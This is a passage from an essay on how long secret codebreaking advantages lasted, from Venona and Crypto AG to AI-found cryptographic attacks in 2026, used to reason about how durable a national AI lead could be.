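More computing power does not help break a one-time pad, because trying every possible pad produces every possible message of that length, with no way to choose among them. Trying every Enigma key on a long message can reveal the right one, because it produces German while almost all the others produce gibberish.

This protection disappears if a clerk uses the same digits twice. If the sender adds 163 to "retreat" in another message, the eavesdropper intercepts 065. Subtracting 065 from 471, again digit by digit, gives 416, which is also the difference between 318 and 902, because the pad cancels out. The eavesdropper can now guess that the first message means "attack", calculate that the second must be 902, and check whether that makes sense.

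Pads are also inconvenient, because a government needs as many random digits as it has digits to send, and couriers must deliver them to every embassy in advance. This is why most countries kept using cipher machines, and why the Soviet Union, which needed enormous quantities of pads, eventually made a mistake.

### Yardley's book

Herbert Yardley ran the United States' codebreaking bureau in the 1920s. Its greatest success came at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where Japan demanded seven tons of battleships for every ten that America had. The bureau's decrypts showed that Tokyo would settle for six, and the American negotiators held out for six.

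The United States ended this lead itself. In 1929 Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, withdrew the bureau's funding because he disapproved of reading other countries' mail. Yardley lost his job, and in 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*. According to American Heritage, he revealed that the bureau had read more than 10,000 diplomatic telegrams from nine countries during the war, and explained how he had solved the Japanese cipher.

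Japan introduced its first diplomatic cipher machine, which the Americans called Red, in the early 1930s. The book probably made Tokyo more eager to use it, although work on the machine may have begun before the book came out, since its Japanese name suggests a design from 1931. A new American team had broken Red by the end of 1936. Japan introduced Purple in 1939, and the same team broke it in 1940. Japan had responded twice with a machine that looked far more secure than what it replaced, and had gained only a few years.

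### Venona

In the early 1940s the Soviet centre that produced one-time pads printed some pages twice. NSA's *COLD WAR I*, a once top-secret history, attributes this to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow, but *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) calls the reasons unknown. The centre sent the duplicates to widely separated offices, so no clerk could notice the duplication.

The US Army had been collecting Soviet telegrams since 1939 without studying them. In February 1943 Gene Grabeel, a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier, began to sort them at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. That autumn Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, had his section put the beginnings and endings of about 5,000 messages on punched cards and compare them by machine. If two messages had the same words in the same place and were enciphered with the same page of a one-time pad,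 their enciphered numbers would match there. The comparison produced the first signs that pages had been reused.

The work was still extremely hard. The codebreakers never found a pad page that the Soviets had used more than twice, and they also had to reconstruct the codebook that clerks used to encode messages before applying the pad. The linguist Meredith Gardner began to break the codebook by using foreign names. Most of them had no entry, so the clerks sent a number for "spell", then the letters, then a number for "end spell". In December 1946 Gardner read part of a two-year-old message from the New York office of the Soviet intelligence service later known as the KGB. The message listed scientists who worked on the atomic bomb.

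NSA's *Venona Story* gives the share of messages that the project, eventually named Venona, could read:

| Messages | Year sent | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow | 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow | 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, both directions | 1943 | about 50% |

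The New York figures rose because more of the duplicated pages were in use each year. The codebreakers translated about 3,000 messages before the project closed in 1980, and each translation took roughly a year of one person's work. Even so, the decrypts helped identify Klaus Fuchs, who had given the Soviets the design work on the bomb, as well as Julius Rosenberg and the British diplomat Donald Maclean.

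Soviet intelligence found out about Venona early. It picked up something about American work on Soviet messages during 1944, and from 1945 it had an agent, William Weisband, in the Russian section at Arlington Hall. Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, received summaries of the translations as part of his job as British liaison officer in Washington from 1949 to 1951. The Soviets could stop using the faulty pads and try to save individual agents, and Philby did warn Maclean, who fled to Moscow in 1951. But as NSA's history of the project points out, they could not get back the old telegrams already held in Virginia.

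Venona was therefore unusually resistant to betrayal, but it only gave the Americans information about the past. They could use it to learn who had spied on them in 1944, but not to predict what the Soviet army would do next.

### Black Friday

After the Second World War, the Americans and British broke ciphers of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, and for a few years the Americans could read much of the Soviet army's traffic. Hatch and Benson (2000) write in *The SIGINT Background*, a history of codebreaking in the Korean War, that the results compared favourably with the successes of the Second World War.

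On 25 August 1948, the US Army intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff for many units to send enciphered messages only by landline. The enciphered radio links went silent one after another and came back with new ciphers and procedures. The codebreakers called the disaster "Black Friday". Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* dates it to Friday 29 October, but according to Hatch and Benson, the losses were spread over several months and none came at the end of a week.

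The codebreakers first blamed normal improvements in Soviet security. NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995) records that opinion later shifted strongly towards espionage. The two explanations are compatible, since the Soviets had probably questioned captured German codebreakers about the weaknesses of Soviet ciphers, just as the Americans had, and Weisband could have told them which ciphers Arlington Hall was reading. According to CrimeReads, both Weisband and Philby probably gave warnings, but Weisband is a much better suspect because Philby did not arrive in Washington until 1949, when the damage had been done.

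The government never charged Weisband with espionage, probably because a trial would have exposed more secrets. He lost his job and spent a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury.

This lead had lasted only about three years, and the Americans did not regain it quickly. Ten years later, an official panel of experts warned that no national strategy should rely on reading high-level Soviet codes. Other sources filled part of the gap. Soviet ministries and factories sent huge numbers of unenciphered telegrams, and the American agencies more than doubled their staff of Russian linguists during 1948 to read them. NSA's *Candle in the Dark* describes these telegrams as a highly productive source on Soviet industry, and even on the labour camps, but they provided only limited information about the leadership.

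### Did the loss leave America blind in Korea?

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, less than two years after the Soviet Union changed its ciphers on "Black Friday", and the Americans had no warning. Stalin had approved the invasion and supplied the tanks, so Soviet military messages might have revealed the preparations if the Americans had still been able to read them.

But the Americans were also paying little attention to Korea. Korea and Japan together were fifteenth on the second of the codebreakers' two target lists. Two half-time cryptanalysts and one linguist worked on North Korea, with a backlog of about 200 intercepted messages. Other traffic contained faint hints that looked like signs of an invasion only afterwards. From late February to mid-May, a Soviet listening network near Vladivostok greatly increased its interest in South Korean communications, and the Soviet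 Union shipped large quantities of bandages and medicine to North Korea and Manchuria.

In 1952 analysts reviewed the unprocessed intercepts from June 1950 and found nothing that would have given advance warning of the Korean War. The earliest message about the war that they could identify was from 27 June, two days after it began, so more Korean linguists would probably not have helped with the messages on hand. The review is little help in judging the effect of Black Friday, because nobody could check what messages in the lost Soviet ciphers would have contained. The loss may have deprived the Americans of a warning, but they might well have missed it anyway.

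### The company that sold the ciphers

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, became rich during the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine. In 1952 he opened Crypto AG in Switzerland, and the company soon became the world's leading supplier of cipher machines. The National Security Archive describes a "handshake deal" in the early 1950s between Hagelin and the American codebreaker William Friedman that let the NSA dictate which countries got secure machines and which got breakable ones.

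In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, each taking half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the ownership, and the electronics company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG on engineering, agreed to pose as the owner if anyone became suspicious. Nearly all the employees, like the customers, didn't know who owned the company. The fullest public account, Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, draws on leaked internal histories from both agencies.

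The electronic machines of the 1970s used shift registers, which are rows of memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the digits move one cell along. The digit that falls off the end becomes part of the key stream, which the machine combines with the message, and the sum of the digits in certain cells fills the gap at the other end. The output looks random, but how hard it is to predict depends on which cells the designer chose to sum and how several registers work together. NSA mathematicians made those choices so that the output would pass a customer's tests and still have a structure they could exploit.

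Such a structure can greatly reduce the work of breaking a cipher. A hypothetical machine with an 80-digit binary key has 2⁸⁰ possible keys, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 38 million years to try them all. If a hidden flaw lets the codebreaker find the first 40 digits separately from the last 40, the same computer has only 2 × 2⁴⁰ possibilities to test and finishes in 37 minutes. Turing's bombe had exploited a similar weakness by separating Enigma's plugboard from its rotors, but Enigma's makers had not put it there on purpose.

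According to Crypto Museum, only one model, a voice encryptor, secretly transmitted its keys. The others were weaker than they looked, but a codebreaker still needed to know the weakness and have a powerful computer. The agencies also had the instruction manuals rewritten to give different customers different ideas of how to operate the machines securely.

### Who bought them, and how much the NSA read

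*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, reports that Crypto AG sold to more than sixty countries. Its customers included Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Argentina, the Vatican and several NATO members. The Germans wanted allies to receive secure machines, but the Americans kept removing allies, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, from the list of countries that would get them.

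By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of all the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG it would have read 29 percent or less. Around 1980 it could read 96 percent of the messages from the electronic machines that the agencies had weakened, but about 7 percent of those from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate.

These decrypts influenced major events. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentine messages. When American forces invaded Panama in 1989, decrypts showed that General Manuel Noriega was hiding in the Vatican's embassy.

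### How the operation survived its customers' suspicions

Crypto AG's customers complained constantly, often with good reason. By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had found the weakness in one of its early electronic machines. The next model was supposed to stay secure against outside attack for at least twenty years. But within two years of its release, Jürg Spörndli, an engineer at the company who didn't know who owned it, worked out how to break the machine with 100 characters of known text. A few months later the Argentine navy found the flaw too.

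Crypto AG's owners had an advantage that Bletchley Park never had, because a worried customer came to them for the repair. The NSA would design a replacement that fixed the flaw the customer had found but left another way in that usually took more computing power to exploit. Argentina accepted such a replacement in 1979. The Argentines also wanted to use the original flaw against their neighbours and asked Crypto AG not to warn those countries, so a country that discovered part of the secret had its own reason to keep it.

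From about 1980, Kjell-Ove Widman, a persuasive Swedish mathematics professor who knew the secret, handled these conversations for the company. When the Argentines learned after the Falklands War that the British and Americans had broken their systems, they summoned him to Buenos Aires. He told them that the weak point must have been an old voice scrambler and that the main machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying those machines.

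In April 1986 a bomb exploded in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. President Ronald Reagan blamed Libya on television and described messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin in such detail that listeners could guess the source. Baldwin had made much the same mistake in 1927. Iran, which like Libya used Crypto AG's machines, questioned the company's salesman Hans Bühler about the disclosure but did not replace them. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic.

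A worse crisis began in March 1992, when Iran arrested Bühler, who knew nothing about the company's real owners, and held him for more than nine months. The Iranian charges did not mention rigged machines, and the CIA concluded that Iran had probably seized him to bargain for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. The BND supplied the one million dollars for his bail. Crypto AG then fired Bühler, who started talking to former colleagues and journalists. In 1994 he said on television, correctly, that the BND was behind the company, but Swiss federal police investigated and found no evidence.

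The BND became too nervous to continue and sold its half to the CIA in 1994. In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published an even better-documented story, with the minutes of a 1975 meeting at which an NSA mathematician discussed Crypto AG's designs. The company blamed disgruntled employees, and the operation continued.

The suspicions didn't end it for several reasons:

- The customers had heard rumours, but had no proof that the new version they had just bought was also weak.
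- Few of them could design a good cipher or judge one.
- Many of the alternatives were no safer. Western agencies had influence over most of the other manufacturers, and they ran smear campaigns against Gretag.
- Friendly governments that knew kept quiet. The Swiss authorities had known since at least 1993 and used the intelligence themselves.

Some customers did escape. Libya bought Gretag machines, and Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own.

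Technology damaged the Crypto AG operation more than press coverage did. From the 1970s, university mathematicians studied ciphers openly and published strong ones, and it became harder to design a weak cipher that would fool them. Good encryption eventually became software that anyone could run, so governments had less need for the Swiss company's expensive machines. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reported that German, American and Swiss journalists revealed the whole story in February 2020.

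### The missing customers

The Soviet Union and China are not on Crypto AG's list of customers. Both made their own ciphers, and neither would have trusted a Western supplier. The agencies could learn about them through Crypto AG's machines only when another country used one to report a conversation with Moscow or Beijing.

The most important qualification to the case for durability is that the American lead lasted much longer against some countries than others. The United States kept its advantage for decades over countries that depended on a foreign supplier, despite leaks, an arrest and repeated technical discoveries. Its broad lead over the Soviet Union, which had its own mathematicians and factories and was good at recruiting spies, lasted about three years. Claims about a decisive lead in AI are mostly about the United States and China, so the loss of the lead over the Soviet Union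 on Black Friday is the closer comparison.

Crypto AG may be a better guide to an AI leader's relationship with everyone else. A government that runs its ministries on another country's AI models could find it very hard to check them for hidden weaknesses, and would have to ask the supplier for repairs. A supplier can also use its power by refusing to sell, as with controls on AI chips, but Crypto AG's owners did better by selling, because a customer whose machine seems to work has little reason to build its own.

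### Ultra after the war

Britain kept Ultra secret from the public for 29 years after the war. The secret was still useful because people around the world went on using Enigma long after 1945 (Thimbleby, 2016, *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*). They might have stopped if they had known that the British had read it on an industrial scale.

Winterbotham's 1974 memoir, *The Ultra Secret*, revealed Ultra to the public, breaking an oath of lifelong secrecy that he had administered to wartime recruits. Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, recalls that it took professional historians completely by surprise. Most of the official historians of the war had not known either. There had been clues. In 1972 John Masterman described how Britain ran its double agents, and a careful reader could have inferred that the British needed a very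 good way of checking what Berlin believed. A French book about Enigma came out in 1973 but attracted little attention.

Thousands of people had worked at Bletchley Park, so a large staff can evidently keep a secret for a generation. They had strong reasons to stay silent, including patriotism and the Official Secrets Act, and no company was trying to hire them for what they knew. But one of them, John Cairncross, gave decrypts to the Soviet Union during the war, so the KGB knew more about Ultra than the British public did for most of those 29 years.

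### How long did the leads last?

| Lead | Length | What ended it | Warning signs for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain over German codes, 1914–18 | 4 years | End of the war | Publication of the Zimmermann telegram |
| Britain over Soviet diplomatic ciphers, 1920–27 | 7 years | Ministers quoted telegrams; Moscow adopted one-time pads | Earlier disclosures in 1920 and 1923 |
| United States over Japanese diplomatic codes, 1919–29 | 10 years | Washington closed its bureau | Few before Yardley's book |
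| Poland, then the Allies, over Enigma, 1932–45 | 12 years, with gaps | Germany's defeat | Captured decrypts, agents' reports, losses at sea |
| United States over Purple, 1940–45 | 5 years | Japan's defeat | A German warning in 1941 |
| United States and Britain over Soviet military ciphers, 1945–48 | 3 years | New ciphers, probably after betrayal | Weisband's access |
| CIA and BND over Crypto AG's customers, 1970–2018 | 48 years | Better public encryption; sale of the company | Technical flaws, Reagan's speech, Bühler, press reports |

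Venona does not fit in the table because the Americans were reading messages the Soviets had already sent. The other seven leads lasted a median of seven years and an average of almost thirteen, but the average falls to about seven without Crypto AG.

Three of the seven leads ended because a war ended. When Germany and Japan surrendered, they were still using the cipher machines that had been broken, so twelve years and five years are minimums for how long those leads could have lasted. Only two of the seven, both over the Soviet Union, clearly ended because the target improved its ciphers in response to what it had learned.

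Counting only the cases that governments or leakers have revealed could also bias the durations, in either direction. A lead that still works is still secret, so this table omits it, and longer leads stay hidden for longer. A historian making this table in 1973 would have left out Ultra. One making it in 2019 would have left out the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG, which is the longest entry by far, and there may be similar cases that are still secret.

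Codebreakers must often have solved a minor cipher and lost it a few weeks later, when the users made a routine change. These short leads tend to be missing from the public record because people don't write memoirs about them and agencies have little reason to declassify them. They probably far outnumber the famous cases, so the typical codebreaking success almost certainly lasted less than seven years. But the table is more likely to understate than to overstate how long the very best leads can last, at least against targets that cannot make their own ciphers.

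## How soon do others make the same discovery?

A secret lead can end without theft or a leak if somebody else makes the same discovery. Cryptology is a good field for measuring how long that takes, because governments have acknowledged several discoveries they made secretly before academics made them openly. In the five clearest cases, the secret discoverers were between two and sixteen years ahead. In October 2026, models at two rival AI companies reached the same major result on the same day.

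### Public-key cryptography

Enigma, Purple and the one-time pad all required the sender and the recipient to share a secret key in advance. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, began to doubt this was necessary. He had read an American wartime paper about a telephone scrambler in which the listener put noise on the line and then subtracted it, so the speaker needed no secret. By January 1970 Ellis had shown that a cipher for written messages could in principle work the same way, but his proof relied on tables too large to build.

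Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ about two months earlier, found a practical version in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while working out which primes somebody multiplied is very hard. With tiny numbers, and in the form that later became standard, it works like this:

1. The recipient picks two primes, 5 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 55, and the number 3.
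2. The sender wants to send the message 4. He works out 4³ = 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9.
3. The recipient raises 9 to the power 7, which gives 4,782,969. Dividing that by 55 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

The 7 undoes the 3 because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of both 5 − 1 and 11 − 1. Anyone who knows the primes 5 and 11 can easily find the 7. An eavesdropper knows only their product, 55, and if the primes were hundreds of digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time.

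In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose they publicly choose the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 4, divides 3⁴ = 81 by 17 and announces the remainder, 13. The other secretly picks 6 and does the same with 3⁶, announcing 15. The first then raises 15 to the power 4, the second raises 13 to the power 6, and both get a remainder of 16 after dividing by 17, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper hears 3, 17, 13 and 15, but could not work out the key if the numbers were large enough.

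Three years after Cocks's discovery, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, a more general form of Cocks's method. None of the five knew about the work at GCHQ, which had been more than six years ahead on the idea, about three and a half on Cocks's method and about two on Williamson's.

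GCHQ gained very little from discovering public-key cryptography first. Computers of the early 1970s were too slow to run the methods conveniently, and officials were reluctant to trust secrets to a mathematical problem that few people had studied. The agency's main customers were embassies and armed forces, which already had couriers to deliver keys. Public-key cryptography is most valuable to parties who have never met, such as a shopper and a website, and they can use it only if somebody publishes it. It also didn't help GCHQ read anyone else's messages. When the agency acknowledged the work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, the American inventors already had the credit and the patents, and had built an industry on the methods.

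### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest documented gap between independent discoveries is for a method of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. DES scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and then replaces small groups of bits according to fixed tables.

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker chooses two messages that differ in a particular way, puts both through this process and compares the results. Mixing the same key into both leaves their difference unchanged, much as a reused one-time pad cancelled out when the Americans compared two Soviet telegrams. The tables do change the difference, but some changes are more common than others. An attacker who knows the most likely chain of changes can look for pairs that followed it, then use them to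 test guesses about the key used in the last round.

For DES, the best such difference gets through two rounds intact about once in 234 tries. The attack on the full cipher works only if the difference gets through six of these two-round stretches in a row, which happens about once in 234⁶ (160 trillion) tries. An attacker would need to have roughly that many messages he chose enciphered with the victim's key, so the attack is hardly practical.

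Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990 and noticed that the Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to withstand it. The NSA also knew about the attack and had asked IBM to keep it secret, because publication would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

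For sixteen years, the NSA could have used the method against foreign ciphers whose designers had never heard of it. How much it did so is still secret. But it wasn't ahead in everything. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack on DES, and his improved 1994 version needed only about a sixteenth as many messages as the differential attack. DES's designers had not tuned its tables to resist Matsui's attack, which suggests that neither IBM nor the NSA had known of it.

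### The SHA correction

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It fails if someone can make two different files with the same fingerprint, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other. The NSA designed a hash function called SHA, which the government published in 1993. Its fingerprints are 160 bits long, so finding a matching pair by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

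In 1995 the government replaced SHA with a version that had one small extra step. The NSA said the step corrected a flaw but did not say what the flaw was. In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that would find a matching pair in the original SHA after about 2⁶¹ attempts, half a million times faster than trial and error. The attack did not work on the corrected version. Outsiders took three years to find the flaw, even though they could tell where to look from the correction.

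| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | more than 6 years |
| Encryption based on prime factors | 1973 | 1977 | 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| The flaw in SHA | by 1995 | 1998 | 3 years |

The median gap is three and a half years. Five cases are too few to show a trend, and three of them come from the same small group at GCHQ. But the sixteen-year gap began when hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies studied ciphers. By 2025, the field's main archive was receiving about 2,300 new papers a year. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) infers from this that the field has a few thousand active researchers. Only a few hundred people might work on any one type of cipher, so many weaknesses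 could remain undiscovered because few people have looked for them.

### How long secret software flaws last

Governments and private brokers keep stocks of software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 of these flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of a given stock each year.

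If that rate *r* stays constant, the share of the stock that nobody else has found after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 5.7 percent, that share is about 75 percent after five years and about 56 percent after ten. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated that somebody else finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year, a much higher rate.

| Found by others each year | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 10 years |
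|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 75% | 56% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 44% | 20% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 33% | 11% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 3% | 0.1% |

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a private group that wrote attacks for a living, and probably included many that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues used bug reports for popular browsers and phones, which thousands of people search hoping for a reward. A government's best secrets are probably more like RAND's sample.

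RAND's data end in 2016, before AI could do this work, and the rate of rediscovery is now almost certainly higher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in almost every program the company tried, including several major encryption libraries. It also says the security community is struggling to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, recalls respected security professionals admitting around mid-2025 that the best models found flaws better than they did.

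If AI raised the rate of rediscovery to 50 percent a year, which is only a guess, the average life of a secret flaw would fall from about 17 years to about 17 months, counting only rediscovery. Rival models might also find the same flaws more often than rival people do, because they have learned from much the same code and papers. That would make a stock of secret flaws less durable, even if the same models could keep refilling it.

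### The attack on HAWK

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it for new standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in the relevant mathematics and mostly gave advice about managing the project.

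The attack exploits a symmetry that earlier reviewers had missed, and it halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic released a working demonstration. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published. HAWK was not yet in use, so no software had to be changed.

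Others were close to the same result. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools more thoroughly. According to Saarinen, HAWK's own designers knew most of the ingredients. A group including the cryptographer Cong Ling had presented a related shortcut at a conference earlier in 2026, and on 25 June it posted another attack, which would have been devastating had its assumptions held. Saarinen spent about two days trying to implement that attack with help from AI models, found that one of the assumptions failed, and published the refutation on 5 July.

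Ling later wrote that AI had "outpaced" the group both times. Anthropic had already told HAWK's designers about its own attack in June and had shared advance copies of its research with the US government. If it had told nobody, the attack would probably have stayed secret for months rather than years, because Ling's group and others with capable models were actively trying to break the scheme and could have found the same symmetry.

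### The attack on McEliece

McEliece is a public-key cipher from 1978 and one of the oldest that quantum computers are not expected to break. *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) describes a quick way to tell a McEliece public key from random data. This shows that the key has a recognizable structure, which an attacker might learn to exploit, but it does not reveal any messages. The paper also outlines a decryption method that depends on unproved assumptions.

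*A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) explains why this does not break the cipher. The designers of the modern version never claimed that its keys look random. Recognizing a key would take an estimated 2¹¹⁴ to 2¹²⁴ operations and at least 13 exabytes of working memory (13 million one-terabyte drives). The researchers could not run the decryption attack from start to finish on a real example of the cipher, even a small one.

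Estimates of the work needed to recover a key fell quickly, however. Within three weeks, Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, calculated that the work would fall below NIST's reference level for all five standard versions, if certain assumptions hold and moving data in and out of memory takes no work. That last condition matters a lot because the memory is so large.

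People found the main idea by accident while trying to build something else. They used AI to check the results, draft some of the proofs and make the attack more efficient. Their paper was one of at least five in 2026 that attacked McEliece or its close relatives. A German researcher posted another of the five at the end of June, and Saarinen's AI experiments extended it within seven weeks. They also solved several public challenges that had been open since 2023, three of them in a few minutes on a laptop, though these challenges used unusually weak settings. Still, if a government had found one of these attacks a year earlier, several separate lines of public research would have shortened its lead.

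### Two refutations on one day

The closest race concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. They conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. A better method might make *c* smaller, but the work would still grow exponentially.

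Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. One of the company's internal models found the core of the method on 16 October 2026 with no human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found a refutation the same day. It also reports that both companies announced their results on 26 October and that their papers give the same formula for the running time.

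This was a huge result for theory, but it gave neither company a practical advantage. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method does no better than trying every setting on any input small enough to fit in a computer. It does better only once the number of switches or conditions reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Both companies found the refutation on the same day. If each had been certain to find it on some random day of the same year, the chance of this would have been 1 in 365, so the timing probably had a common cause. Both companies had models of similar strength, trained on the same published mathematics, and both were trying them on famous open problems that autumn. Governments building AGI with similar computers and methods might likewise reach the same breakthroughs close together, even without spying. One case can't show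 how often this would happen, and other AI discoveries of 2026 are not known to have been made by more than one group.

Publication removed what was left of the lead, since both companies released their papers and computer-checked proofs for anyone to study.

### Does a rumour speed rivals up?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) gives two accounts of how this happened. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's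 prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Nobody outside the dispute can yet settle whether OpenAI worked independently. Buckmaster and Alpöge were certainly working on something substantial, because in November they released a proof for the harder case with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The lead was short on either side's account. If Buckmaster is right, hearing about a method was enough to let a rival publish first, and tighter secrecy might have protected the lead. Secrecy would have made no difference if, as OpenAI maintains, the two groups were approaching the same problem independently.

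A hint helps by shortening the search. Suppose a team has 100 plausible approaches, one of which works, and can test one a day. It will need about 50 days on average. A hint that narrows the list to five cuts this to about three days. But a company with enough AI agents can test all 100 approaches on the first day, so the same hint saves it almost no time. Abundant AI labour could therefore make leaked hints about how something works less important. News that a problem is solvable at all might still matter a great deal, because a rival would then know that the search is worth funding.

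The SHA correction was a very precise hint of this sort. Outsiders took three years to use it because few people were looking and each could try only a few ideas at a time.

### What could a state gain by hiding a break?

AI Frontiers warns that if an AI company discovered how to break public-key encryption in general, its government might swear it to secrecy, since intelligence agencies have usually kept such discoveries to themselves. The government could then read new messages until someone else found the method, and it could also read old ones. Intelligence agencies are widely believed to be storing encrypted messages in the hope of breaking them later, and their targets can't take those messages back, just as the Soviets couldn't take back the telegrams in the Venona files.

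The gain would depend on what the AI had broken. A flaw in a signature scheme such as HAWK lets an attacker forge signatures, perhaps to disguise a malicious program as a genuine update, but it does not let the attacker read stored messages. Each forgery also leaves evidence that the victim might find. A government that kept the attack on HAWK secret would have had to wait for NIST to approve the scheme and for rivals to adopt it before using the attack. That could easily have taken longer than the secret would have lasted.

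Replacing a broken cipher worldwide takes 10 to 20 years, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers. A determined great power can protect its most important messages much faster, as the Soviet armed forces did when they changed their ciphers within months in 1948. The long delay would mostly expose companies, private citizens and governments that buy their security from abroad, as did the governments that Crypto AG's owners exploited for decades.

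Some users already protect themselves against a break that nobody has announced. The privacy service Mullvad encrypts its desktop connections with two public-key methods from different branches of mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent 20 percent chance of containing a flaw known to a rival, there would be a 4 percent chance that both did. The chances might not be independent, though, since an AI that can break one method could be unusually good at breaking the other.

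As a last resort, a rival could give up public-key methods and deliver shared secret keys by hand, as GCHQ's customers did in 1970. The ciphers that use such keys appear much harder to break. Green describes their design as deliberately messy, which leaves an attacker little structure to work with. Mythos Preview's best result against AES, the most widely used of these ciphers, applies to a version weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds and needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Couriers would be impractical for online shopping, but a general staff could rely on them, so the leader could not read everything even if all public-key encryption collapsed.

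A government that secretly broke a cipher would probably have banks and ministries of its own that used the same cipher. It could leave them exposed to anyone else who discovered the break, or it could order them to switch and risk revealing that the cipher was broken. The NSA took that risk when it quietly repaired SHA, and outsiders needed three years to find the flaw. A rival that noticed a similar repair today could have thousands of AI agents looking for the flaw the same day.

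## Would an AI lead grow where codebreaking leads eroded?

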